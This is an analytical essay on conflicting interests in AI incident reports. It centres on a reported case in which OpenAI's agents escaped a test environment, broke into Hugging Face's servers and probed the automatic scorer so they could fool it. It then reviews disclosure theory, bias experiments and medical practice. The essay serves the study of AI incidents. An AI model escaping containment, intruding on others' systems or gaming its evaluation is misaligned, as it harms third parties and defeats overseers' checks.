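# Reports on AI incidents when the developer and the organisation it harmed have conflicting interests

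## What the developer and the victim each know, and what each wants

A post-incident report is a published account of what went wrong, why, and what will change. After an ordinary outage, one company writes it. When an AI system harms someone else, two parties have something to report. The developer, or lab, is the company that built or was testing the system. The victim, or affected party, is the outside organisation or person whose systems, data or safety were harmed.

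In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own by operating software, on a set of hacking exercises. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents had done it (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. The companies then published separate technical reports, on July 27 and August 26, and an outsider who wants to know what happened has to read both and decide which company to believe where they differ.

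### Who holds which evidence

The developer holds most of the evidence about why the agents acted as they did. The most valuable evidence is the transcripts, which log an agent's actions and often include the reasoning that the model wrote out as it went. Hugging Face did not have OpenAI's transcripts. According to the part of its July timeline reprinted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, it combined its own platform logs with agent logs recovered from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. From these it inferred that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had about 1,300 transcripts because OpenAI had invited them in. They concluded that the agents already had a way of producing the answers and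 attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

So Hugging Face's logs were good evidence of what the agents did and weak evidence of motive. But OpenAI also gave the answer-stealing explanation on July 21, when it had the transcripts. Having them didn't mean it had reviewed them, because there were so many. Eric Wallace, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in early August that the company had used AI models to scan over 7 billion logs (Forlini, 2026, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, Fortune).

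The developer also has the prompts it gave the agents, their training history, and its own internal alerts. OpenAI wrote in its August report that a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity in the research environment on June 27. Responders traced it to the same hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Another alert on July 5 led responders to a compromised internal server, which they took offline. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7, and the events that led to the Hugging Face breach began the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* highlighted OpenAI's finding that it had sometimes rewarded models during training for getting results by unintended methods. Hugging Face could not have learned any of this from its own logs. The public knows these facts, which are some of the most damaging to OpenAI,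 because OpenAI chose to publish them.

According to The Decoder, METR, the evaluation group Wijk and Cotra belong to, thinks an outside investigator would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier cases of the same behaviour. The developer controls access to all of these.

The victim knows what the intruder reached and why the defences failed. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents and concluded that the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the hacking exercises. OpenAI could establish part of the damage itself, and reported that agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. But a developer reading transcripts cannot easily tell which of the victim's customers need a warning, or whether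 the models and packages the victim distributes are still sound. It also does not know what weaknesses the victim's systems had before the agents arrived. Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that the intrusion began through two weaknesses in the part of its platform that processes uploaded datasets.

Neither company could identify the incident alone. On July 20, by OpenAI's account, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Until then, Hugging Face had been looking for an unknown attacker, and OpenAI had been investigating odd behaviour on its own network.

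Other organisations held much of the evidence. The agents had reached the internet through flaws in Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran. JFrog confirmed its software's part a day before OpenAI did, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach*. The outside machine that the agents used as a base ran on the cloud service Modal and belonged to one of Modal's customers. The service where the agents stored files appears in OpenAI's report only as "Organization 1". OpenAI and Hugging Face also hired outside security specialists, who will have their own working papers.

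Some of the evidence was publicly accessible. On September 25, Swarm traces published more than 80,000 pieces of the agents' code in *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. A group of outside researchers had decoded the code from links on a public website. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own findings, but it had not known about this list of links, which had stayed online for over two months and contained access keys (by then revoked).

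After smaller incidents, too, different organisations hold different parts of the evidence. According to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), the research lab Transluce found signs that AI agents had made crude attempts to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada in May and June, but did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. The Canadian government could examine its servers and OpenAI could examine its agents' records, but Transluce had access to neither.

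### What each side wants from the account

The developer's most pressing concern is liability. Forlini noted that breaking into another company is a felony when a person does it, but that the law is unclear on whether an agent's acts count as the company's. Schneier, a security expert, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. By late August the attorney general of Alabama had sent a subpoena, and other states had asked OpenAI to preserve documents, Axios reported. Any statement OpenAI makes about who saw which alert may therefore end up before a judge. Its staff repeatedly told a security conference that the models had acted in a way the company "did not intend", a description that also answers the legal question of intent. CrowdStrike, the security firm that helped with the investigation, was there to assist OpenAI's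 outside lawyers. That arrangement can bring its work under privilege, which protects communications with lawyers and work prepared for litigation from disclosure to an opponent. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini expected its handling of the incident to affect the share price.

Protecting trade secrets also limits what can be published of the evidence that only the developer has. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues print no more than thirty verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning and required them to redact some context about how the main model had been trained and used. These may be ordinary commercial precautions, but they leave readers without some information relevant to whether training caused the behaviour.

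The developer's and victim's interests can also conflict over credit for detection. In its July 21 post, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", directly after describing the attack on Hugging Face. According to the August report, the alert that started OpenAI's response came on July 19, six days after the intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it, and concerned separate activity on OpenAI's own network. The July sentence is defensible if read literally, but most readers would have concluded that OpenAI caught the attack.

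The victim is in a better position than the developer to be candid, since it did not cause the harm, but it has customers to keep and failings to explain. In its first notice, Hugging Face said that it had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI, and that the intruder had reached "a limited set of internal datasets". It was open about the two weaknesses. It also listed among its repairs an alerting system that now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Since the intruder had moved through its systems over a weekend, one may suspect that the alarm reached people late, but the notice gives no times to check this against. Hugging Face later asked for user names, repository names and details of internal infrastructure to be removed from the Swarm traces data before its release. There are sound security reasons for each request, but an outsider cannot tell when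 a redaction also spares the victim embarrassment.

The victim may also want something from the developer. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to publish all the agents' traces and to commit $100 million worth of computing power for the community to build cyber defences. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* argued that the size of the claim depends on how the incident is described. If "rogue" agents escaped by themselves, the whole field has a new problem and a fund makes sense, but if an engineer misconfigured a test environment, one company made a mistake and owes an apology. Hugging Face also had an interest in the first explanation because it was a founding member of an alliance that promotes open models for defence, which launched the day after Delangue made his demands.

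The two companies also do business with each other. OpenAI is a customer of Hugging Face, and first called it as a customer, on July 17, to ask whether its own data was safe. After the incident, OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models for security work. OpenAI's announcement used the word "partner" for the two firms in its title and ended with a grateful quotation from Delangue. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Delangue said that day he saw "no malicious intent". He did speak up in August, when he told Forlini that constant monitoring of agent logs was "101", or basic practice, and that he was not sure why any leading lab would go without it. But a victim that depends on the developer has a reason to soften what it writes, and readers cannot measure how much it does so.

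The parties' interests also overlap. Each has a motive to catch the other's mistakes where they disagree, but not where both would prefer the same story, which matters for any text they might sign together. OpenAI and Delangue both called the event "unprecedented". That may well be right, but it is also convenient for both, because an attacker of a wholly new kind makes OpenAI's containment and Hugging Face's defences look less careless. TechSpot reported that some security researchers blamed human error in setting up the test environment.

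Suppliers also have reputations to protect. Modal stated that its platform was "not compromised in any way" and that the opening was in a customer's application. Forlini (2026) noticed in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face then revised its timeline to say the same. OpenAI's later findings agree with Modal's statement. The flaws were in JFrog's software, and its customer had found them. JFrog (2026) praised OpenAI's transparency and spirit of collaboration.

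### The forms an account can take

Separate accounts are reports that each side writes and publishes under its own name. Neither side can cut anything from the other's report, and neither has to reconcile its version with the other's. A joint report is one text that both sides must approve before publication, so either can veto any sentence. A neutral investigator, such as an official board that investigates air crashes, has no stake in the outcome, writes the account itself and can obtain evidence without the parties' consent. The definition includes this power because a disinterested author who relies on the parties for documents can write only about what they hand over.

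One of two common hybrids is a report by one side with contributions from the other. OpenAI said it had contributed to Hugging Face's July timeline, for example. Readers can tell from the name on such a report who had final say over the text, but not who supplied or softened a given passage.

The other hybrid is the invited outside review, in which outsiders investigate on terms that one party sets. Such reviewers may have no stake in who gets the blame but still have an interest in being invited again. Wijk and colleagues conducted one such review without payment, but OpenAI set the dates they were to examine and could redact anything non-public. They wrote that their work depends on good relations with AI companies and that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. They said these considerations affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction, but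 they stand by their substantive conclusions.

### Four tests of an account

Whatever form an account takes, one can ask whether it is complete and accurate, whether others can learn from it, and whether people who trust neither side will believe it.

A complete account includes the important facts that anyone involved could have supplied. An account can contain only true statements and still be incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 24 neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack. Hugging Face's July timeline did not name the program through which the agents had reached the internet, but OpenAI's update a day later did. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's August report omitted the prompt its researchers had given the agents.

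An account is accurate if its assertions are true and its guesses are marked as guesses. Hugging Face seems to have been wrong about the agents' main motive, but it had marked that claim as a guess by writing "as far as we were able to infer". It did have to correct its wording on how long the intrusion lasted. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the whole recovered campaign took about four and a half days and the part inside Hugging Face about two and a half. Such a difference affects which logs a defender should search.

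What others can learn from an account depends on who they are. Forlini found Hugging Face's report more technical, with lines of code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's was almost all prose. Hugging Face's report is probably more useful to people who defend websites, but a rival lab may learn more from OpenAI's history of alerts that staff saw and did not act on. Hugging Face's first notice also had a lesson that any company could use the same week. Commercial AI models had refused to analyse the attack code, so defenders should have a capable model of their own ready beforehand. Technical detail also carries a risk, because a description exact enough to help people repair a weakness may help attackers exploit it elsewhere.

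To believe even a true report, a suspicious reader needs either a way to check it or an author they trust. Delangue demanded the full traces, which would have let readers check the account, but at the end of July OpenAI had not publicly committed to releasing them. Schneier asked his readers to imagine the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model, and thought it would have been an international crisis. American readers would probably not accept that company's own report, even if it were entirely true.

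## What economic theory predicts about interested witnesses

Lying in a post-incident report is a serious risk for a company because a court case or a leaked log may expose the lie, so leaving something out is safer. Since about 1980, economists have studied this kind of omission in models of verifiable disclosure, in which a party with a stake in the audience's conclusion can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. The earliest results were more optimistic than most people would expect.

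### Silence as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, described a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside, and the buyers know that the seller knows. If the label gives no number, buyers should assume the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have promised at least three and charged more. If the seller promises at least six, there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Buyers assume the worst that any vague label could truthfully mean, so the seller may as well give the exact number.

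Sellers with full boxes disclose what they have, which lowers the average contents of the unlabelled boxes. The sellers with the next-fullest boxes then have a reason to disclose too, and so on down to the empty boxes. Economists call this unravelling. The argument assumes that something stops sellers from lying, but it doesn't depend on competitors or a law that compels disclosure.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. He acknowledged that the proof relies on a strong assumption, which is that the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then shows as many of the most favourable pieces as the buyer can absorb, and the buyer can infer only that the rest are no better. Something similar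 would happen if a developer offered to publish a selection from billions of log entries.

If unravelling worked for AI incidents, separate accounts would be enough. Readers would treat a report without a history of internal alerts as an admission that the history was terrible, so the developer would publish the history to avoid that inference. But readers of OpenAI's first post in July did not know there had been earlier alerts, so they could not hold the omission against OpenAI.

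### When the audience cannot tell what a party knows

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. One answer is that investors don't know whether the manager has a forecast. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) describes the model in general terms. A party with evidence can show it or hide it, but a party without evidence can't prove that it has none, so an observer can't tell whether a silent party is hiding something.

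Now suppose buyers in the apple example think there is an even chance that the seller never counted the apples, and that every number up to 100 is equally likely. An uncounted box holds 50 apples on average, which raises the price of every unlabelled box. Sellers who have counted more than about 41 apples say so, sellers who have counted fewer keep quiet, and buyers pay for about 41 apples when the label is blank. If buyers think it 90% likely that the seller counted, this cut-off falls to about 24. Sellers with bad news can always hide among sellers with no news, but silence earns them less as buyers become surer that the seller knows the count.

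Rappoport proved a general version of this. The more evidence an audience expects a party to hold, the less favourably it responds to whatever the party presents, so a party is always better off if people think it has little. A developer therefore benefits when outsiders don't know what it records. Outsiders know it has transcripts, but they can't tell whether anyone has read the relevant ones, whether an alert fired, or whether staff had seen the behaviour in training. A developer that says "We found no earlier cases" may have searched thoroughly or hardly at all. The victim can benefit in a similar way by saying that its logs don't go back far enough.

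A party may also withhold information for innocent reasons. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models parties whose disclosure costs the audience cannot observe. If a company cuts a passage to protect a trade secret or its network, readers see the same gap as if it had cut the passage to hide something shameful.

People may not be suspicious enough of witnesses who withhold information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple disclosure game in which senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of incident reports get very little such feedback, because the withheld facts may never come out.

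### What a rival witness adds

The obvious remedy is to hear from someone with the opposite interest. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985; journal version 1986) tested the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a shrewd audience that understands the subject and the parties' motives may not need competition, because it can infer what a single party is withholding. For a naive or badly informed audience, competition is not enough in general, but it can help a great deal if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. When such an audience is about to settle on a false conclusion, any party that would rather it knew the truth, and can prove it, will speak up.

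*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) similarly finds that adding a competitor never leaves the audience worse off if disclosure is free and every party can prove exactly what happened.

After an AI incident, the weak point in this argument is the condition that a witness "can prove it". Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) point out in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* that most earlier work on rival witnesses, including that of Milgrom and Roberts, assumed that the informed parties all have the same information. But the developer holds nearly all the transcripts. If it wrote that its agents had misunderstood an instruction, the victim might have strong reason to dispute this but no evidence against it. Outsiders did recover some of the agents' logs and code, but none of them could have produced OpenAI's prompts or its alert history.

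The interests of the developer and the organisation it harmed may not be opposed enough if the two do business with each other. Readers who don't know how much that business matters to the harmed organisation cannot interpret what it leaves out.

In a model by Kartik and colleagues, each witness has its own evidence. If disclosure costs nothing, each makes the best case it can, exactly as it would alone, and the audience gains from a second witness only because it hears two cases.

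This prediction changes when disclosure is expensive because lawyers must review every page or rivals may learn trade secrets. A party then withholds some facts that would help it only slightly, so its silence makes it look worse than it is. If it expects a second witness's evidence to correct that impression at no expense to itself, it discloses even less. The information lost can outweigh what the second witness adds, even if the two have opposite interests.

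The effect reverses when concealing information, rather than disclosing it, is costly. A party that stays silent then looks better than it deserves, but it expects the other witness to correct that impression, so it discloses more. Kartik and colleagues give the example of the $70 million fine that the American road safety regulator imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years.

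A developer faces both kinds of cost after an AI incident. Disclosure can lead to lawsuits and reveal trade secrets, while subpoenas or chance discoveries by outsiders can expose concealment. If disclosure costs more overall, as seems likely before any authority asks for documents, the theory gives no reason to expect that a candid report from the victim will make the developer's report more candid.

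Readers can also go wrong by giving equal weight to two honest selections of evidence. In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, Cao and Sun (2026) give an example in which one observation in five is a 9 and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. One advocate shows only 9s and the other only 4s. A reader who weighs the two displays equally arrives at 6.5. Cao and Sun propose giving each side the same number of slots beforehand and tying each slot to a particular observation. A slot stays empty if its owner withholds that observation. One fifth of the visible entries are then 9s, so their average is 5. A newspaper that gives two companies equal space to fill as they like makes the same mistake as the reader who weighs the displays equally.

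### Advocates or a neutral inquirer

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates alone. The first does strictly better, even when the lone investigator is on average as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from allocating the burden of proof, which means deciding in advance who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Readers of incident reports can do something similar. If neither company says whether an alert fired before an attack, a reader can reasonably count the silence against the developer, because the developer would know.

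*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) examines how to motivate investigators when an employer can reward them only according to the final decision. An investigator who must look for evidence on both sides has little incentive to find both, because evidence for one side cancels evidence for the other and leaves the decision unchanged. Two advocates, each paid to win, will both search hard. In an AI incident, a transcript is not much use as evidence until someone reads it, and a victim looking for fault would probably search the developer's logs harder than the developer would, if it had access to them.

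Other comparisons are less favourable to advocates. Kartik and colleagues note that their results on disclosure costs weaken the case for adversarial procedures that Shin and others had made. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh the parties' better information against the inquirer's neutrality. In their model the adversarial verdict depends on the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while the inquirer averages the evidence, and neither method is always better. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that adversarial trials achieve a given level of justice at lower social cost, but that what each side can spend on investigation depends on its wealth. A small firm would therefore be at a disadvantage against a leading lab whose agents had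 damaged its systems.

Shin found that using opposing advocates works better than relying on a lone investigator, even when the investigator knows as much, on average, as the parties do. After an AI incident, an investigator who must ask the developer for documents will know less than the developer, which strengthens the case for advocates. But an investigator who can compel both companies to hand over documents will know more than either, and Shin's result may not hold in that case.

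### An invented example with ten facts

A made-up case shows how much the form of an account can matter. An AI agent has damaged another company's systems, and ten facts would explain how. The developer alone knows five of them, the victim alone knows two, and both know the other three. The developer wants to hide three of its own facts and one shared fact. The victim wants to hide one of its own and a different shared fact. Neither side lies, and each is willing to publish any fact it does not want to hide, including facts that embarrass the other. Readers infer nothing from silence.

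When the two companies report separately, the developer publishes two of its own facts and two shared ones, and the victim publishes one of its own and two shared ones. One shared fact appears in both reports, so the public learns six facts. A reader who compares the reports will notice that each includes a shared fact the other left out, and may wonder what else is missing.

In a joint report, either side can strike out any fact. Four facts survive: the two that the developer doesn't mind, one of the victim's, and one shared fact. The report omits the two shared facts that the companies disagree about, and the reader cannot see that they disagreed.

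Now suppose that the companies show each other everything and then publish separately, with no restrictions. The victim publishes the four facts that the developer would have hidden, and the developer publishes the two that the victim would have hidden, so all ten become public. A neutral investigator with full access would also publish all ten.

An outside review that sees only the developer's evidence starts with eight facts. If it accepts the developer's redactions it loses four and publishes four. These are not the same four as in the joint report, since they include the shared fact that the victim wanted to hide and nothing that only the victim knew. They are also exactly the facts that the developer would have published by itself. Such a review may make the developer's account more believable, but in this example it adds no facts. (A real review can do better, because outsiders may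 notice things in the transcripts that the developer missed.)

Pooling appears to work as well as a neutral investigator and costs less, but it depends on the developer sharing its worst facts. A developer that can foresee the result will not give those facts to a company that is free to publish them. It will probably ask for a confidentiality agreement. If the agreement lets each side publish only what it already knew, the number of public facts falls from ten to six, the same as without pooling. The companies still learn all ten facts, which may help them make repairs. If the agreement requires consent for any statement about the incident, the number falls to four, the same as for the joint report. The hypothetical evidence panel that Cao and Sun describe has the first kind of rule, under which rival research organisations can see each other's results but only the owner may release them.

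Some facts emerge only when someone combines the two sides' evidence. For example, a match between credentials linked OpenAI's investigation to Hugging Face's. An eleventh fact could be of this kind, following from one fact that only the developer knows and one that only the victim knows. The totals would then depend on whether the companies are willing to publish those two facts.

| Form of account | Original ten facts | Eleventh fact follows from two that the companies would publish | Eleventh fact follows from one that the developer hides and one that the victim would publish |
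|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts | 6 | 7, if a reader makes the connection | 6 |
| Joint report with mutual veto | 4 | 5, if neither side objects | 4 |
| Pooled evidence, free publication | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Pooled evidence, each side's own facts only | 6 | 7, if a reader makes the connection | 6 |
| Neutral investigator with full access | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Outside review of the developer's evidence, with its redactions | 4 | 4 | 4 |

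The example favours separate accounts in one respect, because the companies want to hide different shared facts. If both wanted to hide the same one, such as a warning that each received and ignored, separate accounts and the joint report would each give five of the original ten facts. Pooling with free publication would give nine, since neither company would mention that fact. Only the neutral investigator would still publish all ten.

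## Experiments on how taking a side changes the reading of the same facts

People on opposite sides can read the same evidence differently without hiding anything, so two companies that showed each other everything could still end up with different accounts. Economists' models of disclosure leave this out, because they assume that a witness sees the facts clearly and then decides which to reveal. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) recounts a 1954 study in which students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched a bad-tempered football game between their universities and counted the fouls. For each team, the opposing students counted more fouls than the team's own supporters did.

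### The motorcycle lawsuit

The best-known experiments use papers from a real lawsuit in Texas. A car had hit a motorcycle from behind, and the injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from the driver. No witness saw the collision. The driver admitted drinking earlier that day, but the evidence conflicted on whether he was impaired, and the physical evidence did not show how the accident had happened.

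In *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993), Loewenstein, Issacharoff, Camerer and colleagues gave 80 undergraduates and 80 law students the same case file and randomly assigned each to play the motorcyclist or the driver. They told the students that a judge had already ruled on the case using the same file. Each student predicted the judge's award, with a small bonus for coming close, and named the settlement they thought a neutral person would consider fair. The students then negotiated in pairs.

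*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019), which later reused the case, reports that students on the motorcyclist's side predicted an award $14,527 higher on average than students on the driver's side did. Their figure for a fair settlement was $17,709 higher. The judge awarded $30,560, so the gap between the two sides' predictions was almost half the actual award. Students also remembered more of the arguments that favoured their own side. Pairs with a wider gap between them negotiated for longer and were more likely to end without a deal.

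That pattern doesn't prove that biased reading causes failed negotiations, because a stubborn student might both expect to win and refuse to compromise. In 1995 the same four researchers therefore varied when students learned their roles. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, reports that one group learned them before reading the file, and the other only after reading it and making their predictions. The researchers promised not to show anyone's predictions to the other side, so nobody could gain in bargaining by inflating them. Each pair had half an hour to agree, and every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in the experiment's currency, or 50 real cents. Pairs who knew their roles from the start had more biased views, took longer and failed to settle more often. A plausible reason, given by Autor (2006) in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy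 and Bias*, is that it is easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate already made.

Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory (*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, 2019). Again, people who knew their roles before reading settled less often, though the difference was much smaller than in the original. The way they weighed the legal arguments accounted for all of it. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses fit the data, gave most weight to the hypothesis that there was no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call their replication successful, which seems too favourable a description of the result for settlement rates.

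There is stronger evidence that taking a role biases how people read a file. Stark and Milyavsky found this bias among 468 students from twelve American law schools who played lawyers for the two sides. The bias was greater among students who strongly preferred clear answers to ambiguous ones. Biased reading matters more than failed bargaining when deciding who should write an incident report.

### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

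Babcock and colleagues tested a remedy on 49 pairs of business students. In 23 of the pairs, both students had to write down the weaknesses of their own case before they predicted the award. Only one of these pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26. The average gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676 in the pairs that made lists and $21,783 in those that didn't. The smaller gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Average legal fees were about half as high in the pairs that made lists.

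Gentler measures had failed. People who were told about the bias expected their opponents to show it but thought themselves immune. Loewenstein and colleagues also had people write an essay on the other side's point of view, but that did not work either, according to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*.

The remedy may reduce bias less than the 1997 figures suggest. The instructions, which Stark and Milyavsky reprint, also told students that plaintiffs' answers are typically $20,000 higher than defendants'. A student could have adjusted for that figure without thinking about the case any differently. Stark and Milyavsky tested a version without a sentence they considered too suggestive. It still reduced bias in predictions of the award, but bias in what students thought was fair persisted.

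Stark and Milyavsky also mention a study in which the same kind of exercise did not work on practising lawyers with actual cases. The researchers suspected that people with more invested in the outcome are harder to correct. Neither money nor experience seems to correct the bias reliably. In another experiment that Stark and Milyavsky cite, an offer of €100 for accurate predictions of a criminal verdict did not reduce the bias of students playing prosecutors and defenders. In a study of 2,000 civil trials in California, a lawyer's years of practice made no difference to how often the client turned down an offer that was better than the eventual result.

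A company's incident team is probably more like those lawyers than like business students. Still, the exercise takes little effort, and the people drafting a developer's report could list the weaknesses in their own explanation before committing to it. In the 1997 experiment, neither the opponent nor the judge saw the lists. A court might be able to obtain a company's list, though, and the company's lawyers might forbid the exercise for that reason.

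### Experts and whoever hires them

If a company's own staff are biased, it can bring in an outside specialist, as both OpenAI and Hugging Face did. Courts have long relied on outside experts, whose opinions often suit the side that pays them. That alone does not show that payment changed the experts' opinions, because lawyers can pick experts who already agree with them.

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) assigned experts to sides themselves instead of letting lawyers choose them. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and deceived some into thinking they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts scored each offender on two widely used risk-assessment scales. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores.

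The largest effect was d = 0.85, meaning the two groups' average scores were 0.85 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen "prosecution" expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen "defence" expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. Other effects in the study were smaller, and Murrie and colleagues conclude that "some" experts show this allegiance.

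Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reported that the experts still did not think of themselves as biased after Murrie and a co-author later sent them the scores so that they could see how they compared. So an expert can sincerely claim to be independent and still deliver a slanted finding. If a report names who paid for it, readers know which way it may lean, but not how far. Reviewers who work unpaid at a developer's invitation, as METR's did, avoid the pressure of a fee but still know who invited them.

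Sunde and Dror (2021), in *A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics*, tested whether judgment affects the findings of professionals who recover evidence from computers. Bowers (2021), in *Forensics*, reports that the 53 examiners found more or less evidence on a hard drive depending on the background information they had. According to The Justice Gap, examiners whose information hinted weakly at the suspect's guilt found significantly more signs of it.

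The hard-drive study is the closest of these experiments to an incident investigation, because professionals searched a machine for traces of what someone had done. Sunde and Dror varied the background information, not the employer, but an analyst hired by a company usually gets the background information from that company.

According to Simply Forensic's *A study shows Digital forensics experts prone to bias*, Sunde and Dror recommend giving examiners only the context their task requires and checking their performance with fake cases. An analyst reconstructing an AI agent's actions could at least read the logs before reading either company's explanation. Working with no context would be impractical, since an agent's actions are hard to understand without knowing its task.

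A neutral investigator may have expectations too. Autor describes a 2003 experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky, in which volunteers played detectives and questioned people about a staged theft. The researchers told some volunteers that 80% of suspects were guilty and others that 20% were. The figure affected whom the volunteers believed guilty after the interview, and they reported pressing harder on suspects who were innocent. Investigators who interview a developer's staff could make the same mistake if they arrive with a theory, even if they have no client to please.

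### From lawsuits to incident logs

If a developer and the organisation it harmed shared all their evidence and each asked an honest team to write a report, the two reports would probably still differ, as the students' predictions did when both sides had identical files and knew it. The reports might disagree, for example, about whether it was reasonable for OpenAI's on-call staff to let the evaluation continue after the June 27 alert. A contradiction between two accounts is therefore weak evidence that either company is lying.

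Two companies writing a joint report have to resolve the same disagreement. In the experiments, a pair whose offers overlapped settled at the midpoint. That works for money, but there is no midpoint between a misconfigured test environment and a fault in the model's training. If each company favours a different one of these explanations, they could probably agree to write that "a combination of factors" caused the incident, but another lab could not learn from that what to fix.

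People writing an incident report also choose what to compare a company's conduct with. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review a field study in which negotiators for teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania said which other districts were comparable to theirs. Both sides' answers were biased in their own favour. A developer could compare its monitoring with that of other labs, while the organisation it harmed compares it with ordinary security practice. Both comparisons could be accurate and still lead to opposite conclusions about whether the monitoring was adequate.

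These experiments give no figure for how far two incident reports will diverge. The students were arguing about money and the psychologists were scoring risk, and neither group was reconstructing events from logs. Loewenstein and colleagues also chose an ambiguous case because they expected it to produce more bias. Nobody knows what happened at that junction, so the experiments could measure how far apart the two sides were but not which was nearer the truth.

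With good logs, investigators can answer many of the questions that the motorcycle file left open. Two honest teams reading the same server records should agree on when the agents got in. I am less confident that they would agree on the rest of the factual record, because Sunde and Dror's examiners differed over what was on a single hard drive. All the readers in the experiments were human, so we can't tell from the results whether the AI models that OpenAI used to scan its logs would favour OpenAI.

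The 1995 result on timing suggests that an investigator should first ask for documents written before the developer knew which side it would be on. Babcock and colleagues concede that in a real road accident everyone knows their side from the outset, but a developer may not. OpenAI's responders handled the alerts of June 27 and July 5 before the agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the wish to defend the company over that break-in could not have influenced any notes they made at the time. They may have had other reasons to play down an alert, such as wanting the evaluation to finish.

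Loewenstein has also suggested using the bias. According to Scientific American, people with a strong bias cannot imagine that a third party would disagree with them. Two companies that are each sure of being right might therefore both accept a neutral investigator, provided they commit before either has seen a draft. A developer that has read its own transcripts and expects bad findings would lack that confidence and would probably refuse.

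## Field studies in medicine of telling and including the harmed party

Hospitals have been deciding for decades what to tell the people they have harmed, and researchers have studied the disputes that followed. When treatment goes wrong, the hospital holds the records and employs most of the witnesses, the patient bears the harm, and a lawsuit is likely enough to affect what everyone says. An AI developer and the organisation it harmed are in much the same position. Serious AI incidents are still few, but medical injuries are common enough that researchers can compare hundreds of them.

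### How disclosure-and-offer programmes work

*Measuring how healthcare organizations respond after patients experience harm* (Sokol-Hessner, Adams and colleagues, 2025) calls the traditional approach "deny and defend". Under that approach, hospitals forbade clinicians to talk openly with injured patients. In a disclosure-and-offer programme, now usually called a communication-and-resolution programme, the hospital explains what happened and offers to pay for its errors without waiting for a claim.

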